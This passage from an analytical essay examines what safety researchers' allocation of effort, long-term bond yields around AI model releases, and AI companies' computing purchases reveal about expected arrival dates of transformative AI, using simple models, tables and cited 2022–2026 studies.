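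Returns may also diminish faster or more slowly than this. If the value of an extra hour is proportional to 1/x^a, the best split satisfies

p × w / (1 − p) = (s / (1 − s))^a.

Returns are logarithmic when a is 1. The table gives the probability of early arrival implied by an 80% share, for three values of a.

| Value of an extra hour | Equal stakes | Early stakes four times as high | Early stakes twelve times as high |
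|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as the square root of effort (a = ½) | 67% | 33% | 14% |
| Falls in proportion to effort (a = 1) | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| Falls as the square of effort (a = 2) | 94% | 80% | 57% |

When returns to effort diminish slowly, a planner loses little by concentrating on one case, so a modest difference in probability leads to a large difference in effort. Someone who spends 80% of their effort preparing for early arrival may therefore think it nearly certain or give it only one chance in seven.

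An even split is easier to interpret because the right-hand side is then 1 for any value of a, and the formula becomes p = 1 / (1 + w), as in the equal-prize test. If an observer moved the cut-off until half the effort was on each side, they would need to correct only for the stakes.

A real field has no such planner. Suppose each worker spends all their time on either early or late arrival, whichever they think is worth more, and the stakes are four times as high if AI arrives early. Anyone who gives early arrival more than a 20% chance will work on it. If four in five workers put the chance at 25% and the rest put it at 15%, 80% of the effort will go to early arrival, even though nobody thinks it more likely than not.

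### Ord's advice and the five-year book

Ord worries that the field may already lean too far towards early arrival. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and he puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at about one in five.

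He thinks most people should plan for the whole range of timelines rather than choose between short and long ones. Since society is least prepared for early arrival, he wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against it by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he believes professionals already working on the AI transition hedge strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is working on.

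Even a complete list of projects would not show whether the field expects human-level AI soon. If returns are logarithmic, Ord's probability that it arrives within five years would justify devoting 20% of effort to early arrival if the stakes were equal, and 80% if the early stakes were sixteen times as high. A field could therefore devote 80% of its effort to early arrival because it is hedging very cautiously against something it considers unlikely, or because it is confident that AI will come soon.

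Ord's main example of slow work is writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let it have some influence. Since he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI timelines. He explains in *Broad Timelines* that he had hesitated over his earlier book *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and that he is now very glad he wrote it.

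This calculation also shows that a five-year project reveals little about its author's median. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. If a book would do three times as much good as any quick alternative, it is worth writing if there is at least a one in three chance that AI doesn't arrive first. With a constant hazard rate, someone whose median is only a little over three years away could still be right to start a five-year book.

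The 80% figure leaves out an extra advantage of direct work, which is that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. Ord thinks this advantage can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

He also wants planners to remember how much the world can change. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will be two presidential terms on from the current one, different companies may lead the field, and China may have built its own chip industry. Plans that rely on today's leaders will be worth less, while some proposals that seem politically impossible now may have become realistic. This is a reason to do some slow, general work, but also to put off specific planning for 2035 until more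 is known. So if people do little work on late arrival today, it could be because they can't foresee the conditions well enough to plan for them, rather than because they think late arrival is unlikely.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Wiblin (2026), Ord accepted that work aimed at early arrival has special advantages, because it is more concrete and more neglected. But he rejected the advice that everyone should choose projects that would produce results within a year or two, and said that people should specialise, with different groups covering different dates. If the field specialised in this way, individual careers would reveal even less about when people expect human-level AI. Suppose a hundred people all gave early arrival a 50% chance and thought its stakes four times as high. Eighty of them should then work on it full time. Judged by their jobs, those eighty would seem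 convinced that AI was coming soon and the other twenty convinced that it was not.

### Leverage and transfer

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should focus on short timelines. He forecast the full automation of AI research and development, giving it a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. In the simplest model, a 25% chance of early arrival would justify giving it 80% of the effort if its stakes were twelve times as high, and a 50% chance would do so if they were four times as high. Greenblatt didn't give a weight, so his recommendation could follow from his earlier dates, from higher early stakes, or from both.

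He argued that effort does more good if AI arrives soon, because people can aim their work better at a world that has changed less and think more practically about events that are close. He also thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that most interventions do more good when the danger is greater. He also mentioned that early arrival is neglected, but logarithmic returns already account for this, since an hour is worth more where fewer hours have been spent. An observer who raised the stakes weight for neglect would count it twice.

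Greenblatt also expects work on short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks that work on long timelines is less useful if it comes early. This changes the inference a good deal, because the simple model assumed that each kind of work is useless in the other case. Suppose that an hour of early-arrival work counts as half an hour of late-arrival work if AI comes late. The best split then satisfies

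p × w / s = (1 − p) × ½ / (1 − s + ½s).

With an 80% share and equal stakes, p is 40%, half what the simple model gave. The planner would put most of the effort into the case she thought less likely, because much of that work would still help in the other case.

One reader objected that focusing on short timelines can do harm. The reader wrote that Anthropic and others justify working at the frontier by saying that powerful AI could come soon and that a careful company should be there when it does, and that they then push the frontier forward. If that is right, some plans that assume early arrival also make it more likely. Counting the people who joined such plans would then measure one of the causes of the arrival date as well as a belief about it.

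The counterargument Greenblatt found most appealing was that much of the work should aim to make a good future better, not only prevent disaster, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim but was very unsure about both. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) had explored this argument two months earlier, comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

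Forethought, a research organisation, pointed out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two of its researchers separately estimated the chance of a future close to the best possible if AI does not take over. One put it at 21% if human-level AI arrives in 2027 and 27% if it arrives in 2035, and the other at 4.4% and 6.8%. They expected a rushed transition in 2027 to make it easier for a few people to seize power. Both gave lower figures for 2045 than for 2035, largely because they thought authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by then.

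The two researchers' probabilities differed by a factor of about four or five, but they roughly agreed that preventing a takeover was worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. For 2027 to have a stakes weight of four relative to 2035, the same percentage increase in effort would have to reduce the risk of takeover five or six times as much in 2027 as in 2035. But the researchers warned that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the most valuable date. If their own estimate of the weight can change from one day to the next, an observer is unlikely to be able to infer it from their behaviour.

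The best date to focus on also depended on a person's role and the kind of work. Forethought advised experienced people who could start work on preventing AI takeover immediately to focus on the earliest dates. It thought funders trying to prevent takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035, since it takes time to turn money into trained staff and new projects. For work on improving the future in other ways, it tentatively recommended planning for around 2045. All three groups could follow this advice and still agree on how likely each arrival date was.

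Another reader of Ord's post, who had earlier written an essay called *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, thought the field was hedging badly against AI arriving early. This reader thought too many people were trying to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and too few were trying to delay AI, because alignment researchers are less likely to succeed if they have less time. The reader added that researchers on AI's other problems tend to assume long timelines, and said they had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

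Ord and this reader looked at the same field, and one saw a possible bet on early arrival where the other saw too little preparation for it. They differ partly over how to classify the work. Someone may start an alignment project because they expect AI soon, even though the project would need twenty years to succeed. An observer could count it as early-arrival effort because of the worker's motive, or exclude it because the result would come too late. If alignment research makes up half of a field's effort, reclassifying it changes the early share by 50 percentage points, even though the work stays the same.

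### When to work and when to spend

The dispute over timing predates the current forecasts. In a 2014 paper, Ord asked when work on reducing existential risk (human extinction or something as bad) does the most good. Waiting until a danger is close makes it easier to see what would help. But a change of direction achieves more if it comes early, and learning and recruiting bring benefits in all the years that follow. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so extra staff can't speed it up at the end.

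Ord recommended that the field put more work over the following decade into setting its direction, improving its skills and growing, with direct work on the risks coming later. A field that took this advice would have moved from recruitment to direct research by about 2024 even if its members had never changed their median dates. An observer who saw only the move might have thought the members now expected AI sooner.

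Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report was partly a response to this advice. If AI came early, there might be no "later" in which to do the direct work. Many people would have the chance to prepare for late arrival, but only those already working could prepare for early arrival. He took "soon" to mean within 20 years, and "later" to mean the 50 or so years after that, and compared the value of a little extra work on each:

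value of early work / value of late work = (pE / pL) × (nE / nL) × (rL / rE).

Here E and L stand for early and late arrival, and p is the probability of each. The factor n measures how useful present work will be, given how poorly people can foresee the problem, and r is the total work the problem will receive before AI arrives.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the probabilities, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for total work, which multiply to about 3.3. His colleagues thought early arrival between a fifth and a quarter as likely as late arrival, but by this calculation an extra hour of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as an extra hour on late arrival.

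That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in the work done so far leads to a 1% increase in the total ever done. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much as early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so extra work on early arrival was worth about two-thirds as much as extra work on late arrival.

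He expected the truth to lie between these results and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early arrival. Individual estimates varied enormously, with those for total work ranging from 1.4 to 30. The first calculation gives 0.12 using the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 using the highest. He warned that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion, and that a different assumption about diminishing returns could change it substantially.

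His point about future workers can be added to the simple model. Suppose people who join later will contribute F times as much late-arrival work as the whole field does now on everything. The best split then satisfies

p × w / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s + F).

If the stakes are equal and 80% of present effort goes to preparing for early arrival, p falls from 80% to 40% when F is 1, and to 16% when F is 4. A field that expects plenty of help later should therefore put most of its present effort into preparing for early arrival, even if it thinks early arrival is unlikely.

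Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid work that will probably look foolish afterwards. Someone who gives early arrival a small chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will most likely seem to have wasted the time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists, among common mistakes, choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does most good. If safety workers make this mistake, they will put too little effort into preparing for early arrival, and an observer who assumes they are choosing well will infer a median that is too late.

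Cotton-Barratt used "soon" for the period up to 2035. In 2026, Ord used 2035 to illustrate a fairly long wait. So when they seem to disagree about whether the field neglects early arrival, they are partly talking about different years.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast a funder should spend its money. The model assumes that a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and each year divides it between research, gaining influence over AI developers, and savings. Savings grow, but influence fades and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance that AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

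The funder wants the highest overall chance of success, weighting each possible arrival date by its probability. A computer program searches for the spending plan that achieves this, but doesn't always find the best one. The next table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend per year, on average, from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
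|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A funder with an earlier median date should spend faster at every level of difficulty, so the spending rate is some evidence about dates. In this table, a funder that spends 30% a year must have a median well before 2040. Lower rates are more ambiguous. A funder that spends 15% a year could have a median of 2050 and think the problem is easy, or have a median in the 2030s and think it is harder.

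Actual spending was at most 3% a year, which is below every figure in the table. Taken literally, that rate would imply a median well after 2050. But Cook and Corlouer treated low spending as a mistake to correct, not as evidence of what funders believed. They also noted that funders seemed short of both grant assessors and good projects that could absorb much more money. A funder in that position may spend slowly even if it expects human-level AI soon.

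The program has about 40 adjustable inputs, including how fast savings grow and how quickly returns diminish. Cook wrote that he had thought about each of his estimates for at least five minutes, but sometimes for only that long. Changing some of these estimates can make the spending rate stop depending on the median. A funder with a 2050 median should sometimes spend quickly, because influence may be essential and may soon fade or become too expensive. A funder with a 2030 median should occasionally save, because success may be unlikely if AI comes soon, while a few decades of preparation could greatly improve the odds if it comes late.

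The model also leaves out reasons for spending quickly that have nothing to do with AI. More than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer used to estimate the available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. A funder worried about such a bankruptcy would have wanted to spend early, whatever its median date for human-level AI.

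Even an accurate model would reveal little about a funder's median date if many spending plans were nearly as good as the best one. Cook and Corlouer compared the best plan with spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence. The best plan was 39% better with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a 2050 median and a hard problem. A funder who expected late arrival would therefore have had little reason to work out the best rate.

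Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by adjusting its spending when its beliefs about timelines change. A funder that went from near certainty in a medium timeline to near certainty in a short one gained 40%, and one that went the other way gained 20%. But small changes in belief had relatively little effect on the best plan, particularly for a funder that began roughly undecided. This makes it hard to infer a funder's beliefs from its spending, since a large difference in belief may produce only a small difference in spending.

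The year of heaviest spending is also an unreliable guide to when a funder thinks AI is most likely to arrive. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that in some of the results the most intense effort began only after the single most likely arrival year, and thought this odd enough that it might count against the model. Such a delay can make sense while the field's resources are growing faster than the chance of AI arriving in each year is falling, because the benefit of extra preparation then outweighs the risk of waiting.

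### Counting staff

McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated how many full-time workers the field had. He had made similar estimates in 2022.

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Readers pointed out organisations missing from the count, so the true totals are probably higher. The share of non-technical workers rose from 25% to 45%, but this doesn't show how the field divides its effort between early and late arrival dates, because both technical and non-technical work can be short-term or long-term. Technical research includes tests of current models as well as theory that may take decades to be useful, and non-technical work includes lobbying for a bill this year as well as climbing the ranks of a government department.

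The shift into policy could reflect an expectation of either short or long timelines. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence fades with a half-life of about three years, so people moving into policy might be preparing for AI that is close. But Ord lists climbing the ladder in government among the projects that need a long time to pay off, so the same move might suggest that people expect to have that time. Or policy jobs may simply have become easier to fund and fill after ChatGPT made governments interested in AI.

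The figures are more useful for estimating how much safety work will be done later. The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025. If that continued, it would do sixteen times as much work over the next ten years as over the next three. At 20% a year, it would do seven times as much. Both ratios are close to the factor of ten that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave for early and late arrival, although the periods are different. They suggest that a large share of present effort could go to preparing for early arrival even if most of the field expected AI to arrive late.

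To infer probabilities from how workers divide their effort, an observer would need to ask them how much good each project would do if human-level AI arrived in, say, 2029, 2035 or 2045. Their answers would show how much work done for one arrival date would still be useful at another, and how workers weigh the stakes. But the observer could just as easily ask what probability they give each date, and would then be relying on stated forecasts again.

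The observer would also have to choose between counting hours and counting grants. If the field followed Forethought's advice on preventing takeover, experienced staff would prepare for the earliest arrival dates while funders concentrated on dates nearer 2035. Counting hours would then give an earlier median than counting grants, even if staff and funders agreed about when AI will arrive.

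## Interest rates and the arrival of advanced AI

AI safety workers and their funders are a small group with unusual beliefs. Investors who buy thirty-year government bonds are a much larger group, and their plans also depend on the coming decades. If they expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone before the bonds were repaid, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more interest. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome.

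An academic version from November 2023, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, covers two extreme outcomes. Either AI does what people intend and makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, or it makes humanity extinct.

### Why wealth or death would raise rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Someone who lends £100 for a year gives up some consumption now for a little more later. The later money is worth less to them if they are impatient, if they might be dead by then, or if they expect to be much richer, since an extra pound means less to a rich person. The rate has to make up for all of this, so roughly

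r = ρ + δ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of death and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. The coefficient θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If θ is 1, becoming 10% richer makes an extra pound worth about 10% less. Economists call the formula the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who also showed how to measure probabilities from choices.

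With 1% impatience, 2% growth and θ equal to 1, the real rate is 3%. An extra 3% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 6%. If people instead expect 10% growth and no extra extinction risk, the rate is 11%. Economists usually set θ between about 0.5 and 5, and the choice matters a good deal when growth is fast.

| What people expect | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 2% | 3% | 5% |
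| 2% growth and a 3% yearly risk of extinction | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% growth | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% growth | 16% | 31% | 61% |

Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used had never gone above 5%. At the end of 2022 the American thirty-year real rate was 1.6%, and in 2021 the British government had sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not give a high probability to either kind of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, and that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten. Either the investors were right, or bonds were badly mispriced and anyone who knew this could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising. They called this the best existing evidence of its kind, but only one of several models that a forecaster should consider.

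They preferred interest rates to share prices because the hope of abundance and the fear of extinction both push rates up. An AI company's shares might soar if AI goes well, but would be worthless if it kills everyone. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the post, also points out that interest rates affect the value of every other asset. Even if AI goes well, higher rates make distant profits worth less today, so share prices could fall.

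### Growth, death and saving

To test the link with growth, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. These bonds give a real rate without an estimate of expected inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, when real rates were higher, growth tended to be faster over the next ten to twenty years. The periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so the graphs contain fewer independent observations than they seem to.

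The academic version added professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89 countries. On average across its regressions, a one-percentage-point rise in expected ten-year growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. That supports the direction of the theory but suggests a θ nearer 0.5 than 1. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues replied that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. It probably would if investors were sure it was coming, but the effect of a modest chance of such growth might be hard to detect.

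A correlation does not show that growth expectations cause higher rates. The November 2023 version was meant to test this using news about patents, but that part was unfinished. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term rates. In the latest version (July 2026) of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi say that the June 2026 version of the interest-rate paper finds a positive correlation, whereas earlier studies found a modest or negative one.

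The evidence on how the prospect of death changes behaviour comes mainly from studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had underestimated how long they would live invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their beliefs. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

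People seem to invest less in a future they may not see. But none of these studies measured the effect on a country's interest rate, and people who fear a disaster they might survive could save more to prepare for it. The Cold War is the closest there is to a test on a whole population, but the two 2023 versions differ on what it showed. The post cites studies in which people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the academic version describes most of the same literature as linking more fear with more saving.

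### What yields did when new models came out

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move bond yields. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid, so yields fall when bond prices rise. Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields around the release of major AI models. They reported their first results, covering 2023 and 2024, in a Project Syndicate article, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (2025). Yields on ten-, twenty- and thirty-year US government bonds fell around the releases, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

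The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released models, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

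Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, fewer than 1% of the repetitions produced a change in the ten-year yield as extreme as the real one. Correcting for the number of bonds they tested raised this figure to about 4%. With a window of 30 days on each side, it was 13%, which is weak evidence. Removing any one release made little difference, but removing certain groups of two or three made the result statistically insignificant.

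They then separated the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for "general AI" moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13). Yields fell clearly only around the 17, when forecasters had apparently decided that AI was progressing faster. By Chow and colleagues' argument, yields should have risen around those releases. Björkegren built on the first version of the study in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), and found that yields fell when companies released closed models but rose when they released models that anyone could download.

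Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations for the fall. In a simple model where everyone shares the economy's fortunes, investors might have lowered their growth forecasts, become less worried about extinction, or become less hopeful of an abundance so great that money stops mattering. With θ equal to 2, the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by θ but not the chance of an extreme outcome. The yield reflects only the sum of the two effects, so any mixture with the same sum would fit equally well.

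Over 30 releases, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have had to fall by a total of 2.93 percentage points, so it must have been at least 2.93% when ChatGPT came out. A constant annual chance of 2.93% gives an even chance within about 23 years. Under this explanation, then, investors in late 2022 had a median date for extinction or abundance no later than about 2046. Chow and colleagues looked at yields from almost the same month and concluded that investors expected neither for decades. Andrews and Farboodi consider the changes surprisingly large and their model's assumptions implausible. They conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

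### Who gains from AI, and who sets the rate

The simple model assumes that everyone gets richer together and can borrow against their future wealth. Suppose AI is about to make the owners of technology shares richer by 10% a year, while workers who expect to lose their jobs expect to consume 2% less each year. With 1% impatience and θ equal to 1, the owners would lend only at 11% or more, but the workers would accept as little as −1%. If the owners could borrow freely, they would push the rate up to somewhere between the two. But if nobody accepts future AI profits as security, and the owners have no bonds left to sell, the workers' saving sets the rate, which can be close to −1% even though the economy as a whole is about to boom.

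Chow and colleagues had considered both problems. In the simplest models with limits on borrowing, the interest rate is lower but responds to growth as much as it does without them. They added that the rich have more influence on bond markets because they have more money, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting.

A model by the economist Caleb Maresca challenges this. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule with θ equal to 1 would give a rate of 12%. In Andrews and Farboodi's account, wealth shifts towards people who own risky assets, and those who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. But in an earlier model by Maresca, interest rates soared as people raced to invest. The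 newsletter Blockworks quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

Rates could also fall without anyone becoming poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero argues that the profits from an AI boom go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of the money, increasing the supply available to lend. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), suggest instead that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against a US government default should have become cheaper around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this, but AI could also have affected the company bonds they used as a second check.

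Uncertainty about growth can lower rates too, because people save more when they might end up poor. If yearly growth varies around its average with variance V, the formula gains a term:

r = ρ + δ + θg − ½θ²V.

With θ equal to 2, steady growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 5%. If people expect AI to double average growth to 4%, but with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls to 1% (1% + 8% − 8%). PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues partly on these grounds that AI may lower rates for some time, though PIMCO manages bond funds and stands to gain if investors agree. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, changes in uncertainty explain very little of the fall in interest rates around AI releases.

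Another objection is that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Philip Trammell, whose work Chow and colleagues discuss, shows that a steady supply of new goods could keep an extra pound valuable however rich people become. For example, people who expect AI to bring a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to life have a good reason to save for it. Expected growth would then leave interest rates unchanged, while a risk of extinction would still raise them.

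### Rates through 2026

Long-term real rates had fallen for decades before rising sharply in the early 2020s. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, attributes a fall of about five percentage points in rich countries to changes in the supply of and demand for capital. In August 2026, economists were still trying to explain the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. They looked at how rates moved when news came out about government budgets, AI and monetary policy, and found that none of the three explained the rise. The AI finding fits with Andrews and Farboodi's result that AI releases lowered yields.

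AI can also affect interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the world. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, says that companies' heavy borrowing and spending on data centres puts upward pressure on rates, which weaker housing investment has so far offset. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer high but very uncertain growth expectations from the same spending. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, one of the original argument's three authors, discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were not yet showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

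Real rates can move a long way for reasons other than AI, as they did in 2022. The American ten-year real rate rose from below −1% in March to 1.6% at the end of December, and most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. With θ equal to 1, an observer who attributed the whole rise to AI would have concluded that investors had raised their forecast of yearly growth, or of the yearly risk of extinction, by more than 2.6 percentage points.

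### Can a trader who is right make money?

Chow and colleagues relied on the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it. Someone who thinks long-term rates are too low can borrow a bond, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply if rates rise. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end jumped from 1.6% to 4%, its price would halve. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, traders could make at least $1 trillion from American government bonds alone.

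A reply on the same forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, argues that no such profit is available. A bet on AI arriving soon ties up the trader's money until it is of little use to them, because they are either dead or living in a world where everyone is so rich that extra money hardly matters. Someone who expects AI soon would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is far too small to move interest rates.

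This objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out every profit. Suppose AI arrives in 2035 and most investors see it coming in 2032. Rates rise in 2032, and the trader has three years to use the winnings. If investors notice only a few weeks before AI arrives, the winnings come too late to be useful. The trader therefore has to be right about when other investors will change their minds, as well as about AI. Rates can also fall in the meantime. A trader who bet on higher yields each time a new model brought the Metaculus date forward would have lost money on average.

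So long-term rates could stay too low for years even if some well-informed people were sure they were too low. But this objection doesn't apply to one of Chow and colleagues' suggestions, which is that a charity could borrow at a low rate to pay for safety work. The charity gains from being right about AI even if no other investor ever agrees.

### From a yield to a median

Suppose that everyone agrees on the probability q that AI arrives before a bond is repaid in T years. Let w be the stakes weight of the bondholder's money if AI has arrived, as in the equal-prize test. The expectation of AI then multiplies the bond's price by 1 − q + qw, which changes its yearly yield by about

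−ln(1 − q + qw) / T.

In the next table AI always has a 50% chance of arriving within thirty years, so the median date never changes.

| What a pound is worth to the bondholder after AI arrives | Change in the thirty-year yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because of extinction or complete abundance | +2.3 points |
| A quarter as much | +1.6 points |
| The same | none |
| Twice as much, because the bondholder has lost income | −1.4 points |

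Even the largest of these changes is smaller than the rise in the ten-year rate during 2022. The 31% rate in the earlier example applies only if investors are certain that 30% growth is about to begin. Bonds that are repaid sooner give a clearer signal. If money becomes worthless when AI arrives, a 50% chance of arrival within ten years adds 6.9 points to the ten-year yield, while a 10% chance adds only about one point. That is why Chow and colleagues could reject very early dates with more confidence than later ones.

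Inferring investors' forecasts from the yield is just as uncertain. Suppose expectations about AI have raised the thirty-year yield by exactly 0.74 percentage points. If investors expect AI to make money worthless, this rise implies that they give it a 20% chance of arriving within thirty years. If they expect money to keep 60% of its value, the implied chance is 50%, and if they expect it to keep 70%, the implied chance is 67%. The same yield is therefore consistent with a median arrival date after, at or before the bond's repayment date.

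The observer would also have to know what the yield would have been if nobody expected AI. The Ramsey rule is a poor guide to this. With 1% impatience and θ equal to 1, the rule implies that the −2.4% yield on Britain's fifty-year bond reflected an expectation that consumption would shrink by 3.4% a year, or by more than 80% over fifty years. Investors surely did not expect that. Pension funds buy such bonds because they have promised pensions that rise with inflation, and they will accept a poor return in exchange for certainty.

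People don't agree on q either. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' expectations. Suppose that people with 5% of the wealth give AI a 90% chance of arriving within thirty years, and everyone else gives it 10%. The wealth-weighted average is 14%. If a boom in technology shares then raises the first group's share of wealth to 25%, the average rises to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

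## What AI companies' computing purchases imply

The people who run AI companies know much more about how AI is made than most bondholders do, and they have to decide how much computing capacity to buy a year or two before they can use it. If they expected human-level AI very soon, it seems they should buy as much as they could get. Some critics conclude from their purchases that these executives don't believe their own forecasts. Others see the industry's enormous spending as a sign that human-level AI is close.

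### Amodei's forecast

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told an audience at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, according to Fortune (2026). The following month he was more careful and gave probabilities in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

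Most of these probabilities are for what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He means AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use a computer as an office worker does, and can interact with the physical world. This standard is at least as demanding as human-level AI.

| What Amodei forecast in February 2026 | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| Country of geniuses | one to two years, "maybe" one to three | about 50% |
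| Country of geniuses | ten years | 90%, later "99%, 95%" |
| AI that does software engineering from start to finish | one to two years | nearly certain, barring major disruptions |
| Trillions of dollars in revenue from AI | before 2030 | hard to see it not happening |

His median was therefore between early 2028 and early 2029. He also gave a 90% chance of arrival within ten years. He assigned 5% to disasters, such as a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, and the other 5% to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. His median and his ten-year estimate are fairly consistent. With a constant hazard rate, a median three years away gives a 90% chance within ten years, and a median two years away gives 97%.

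Patel asked how Amodei could believe this and still boast of buying computing capacity more responsibly than his competitors. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year in wages, so AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can would be worth trillions. Patel thought Amodei's caution would be rational for someone who expected slower progress.

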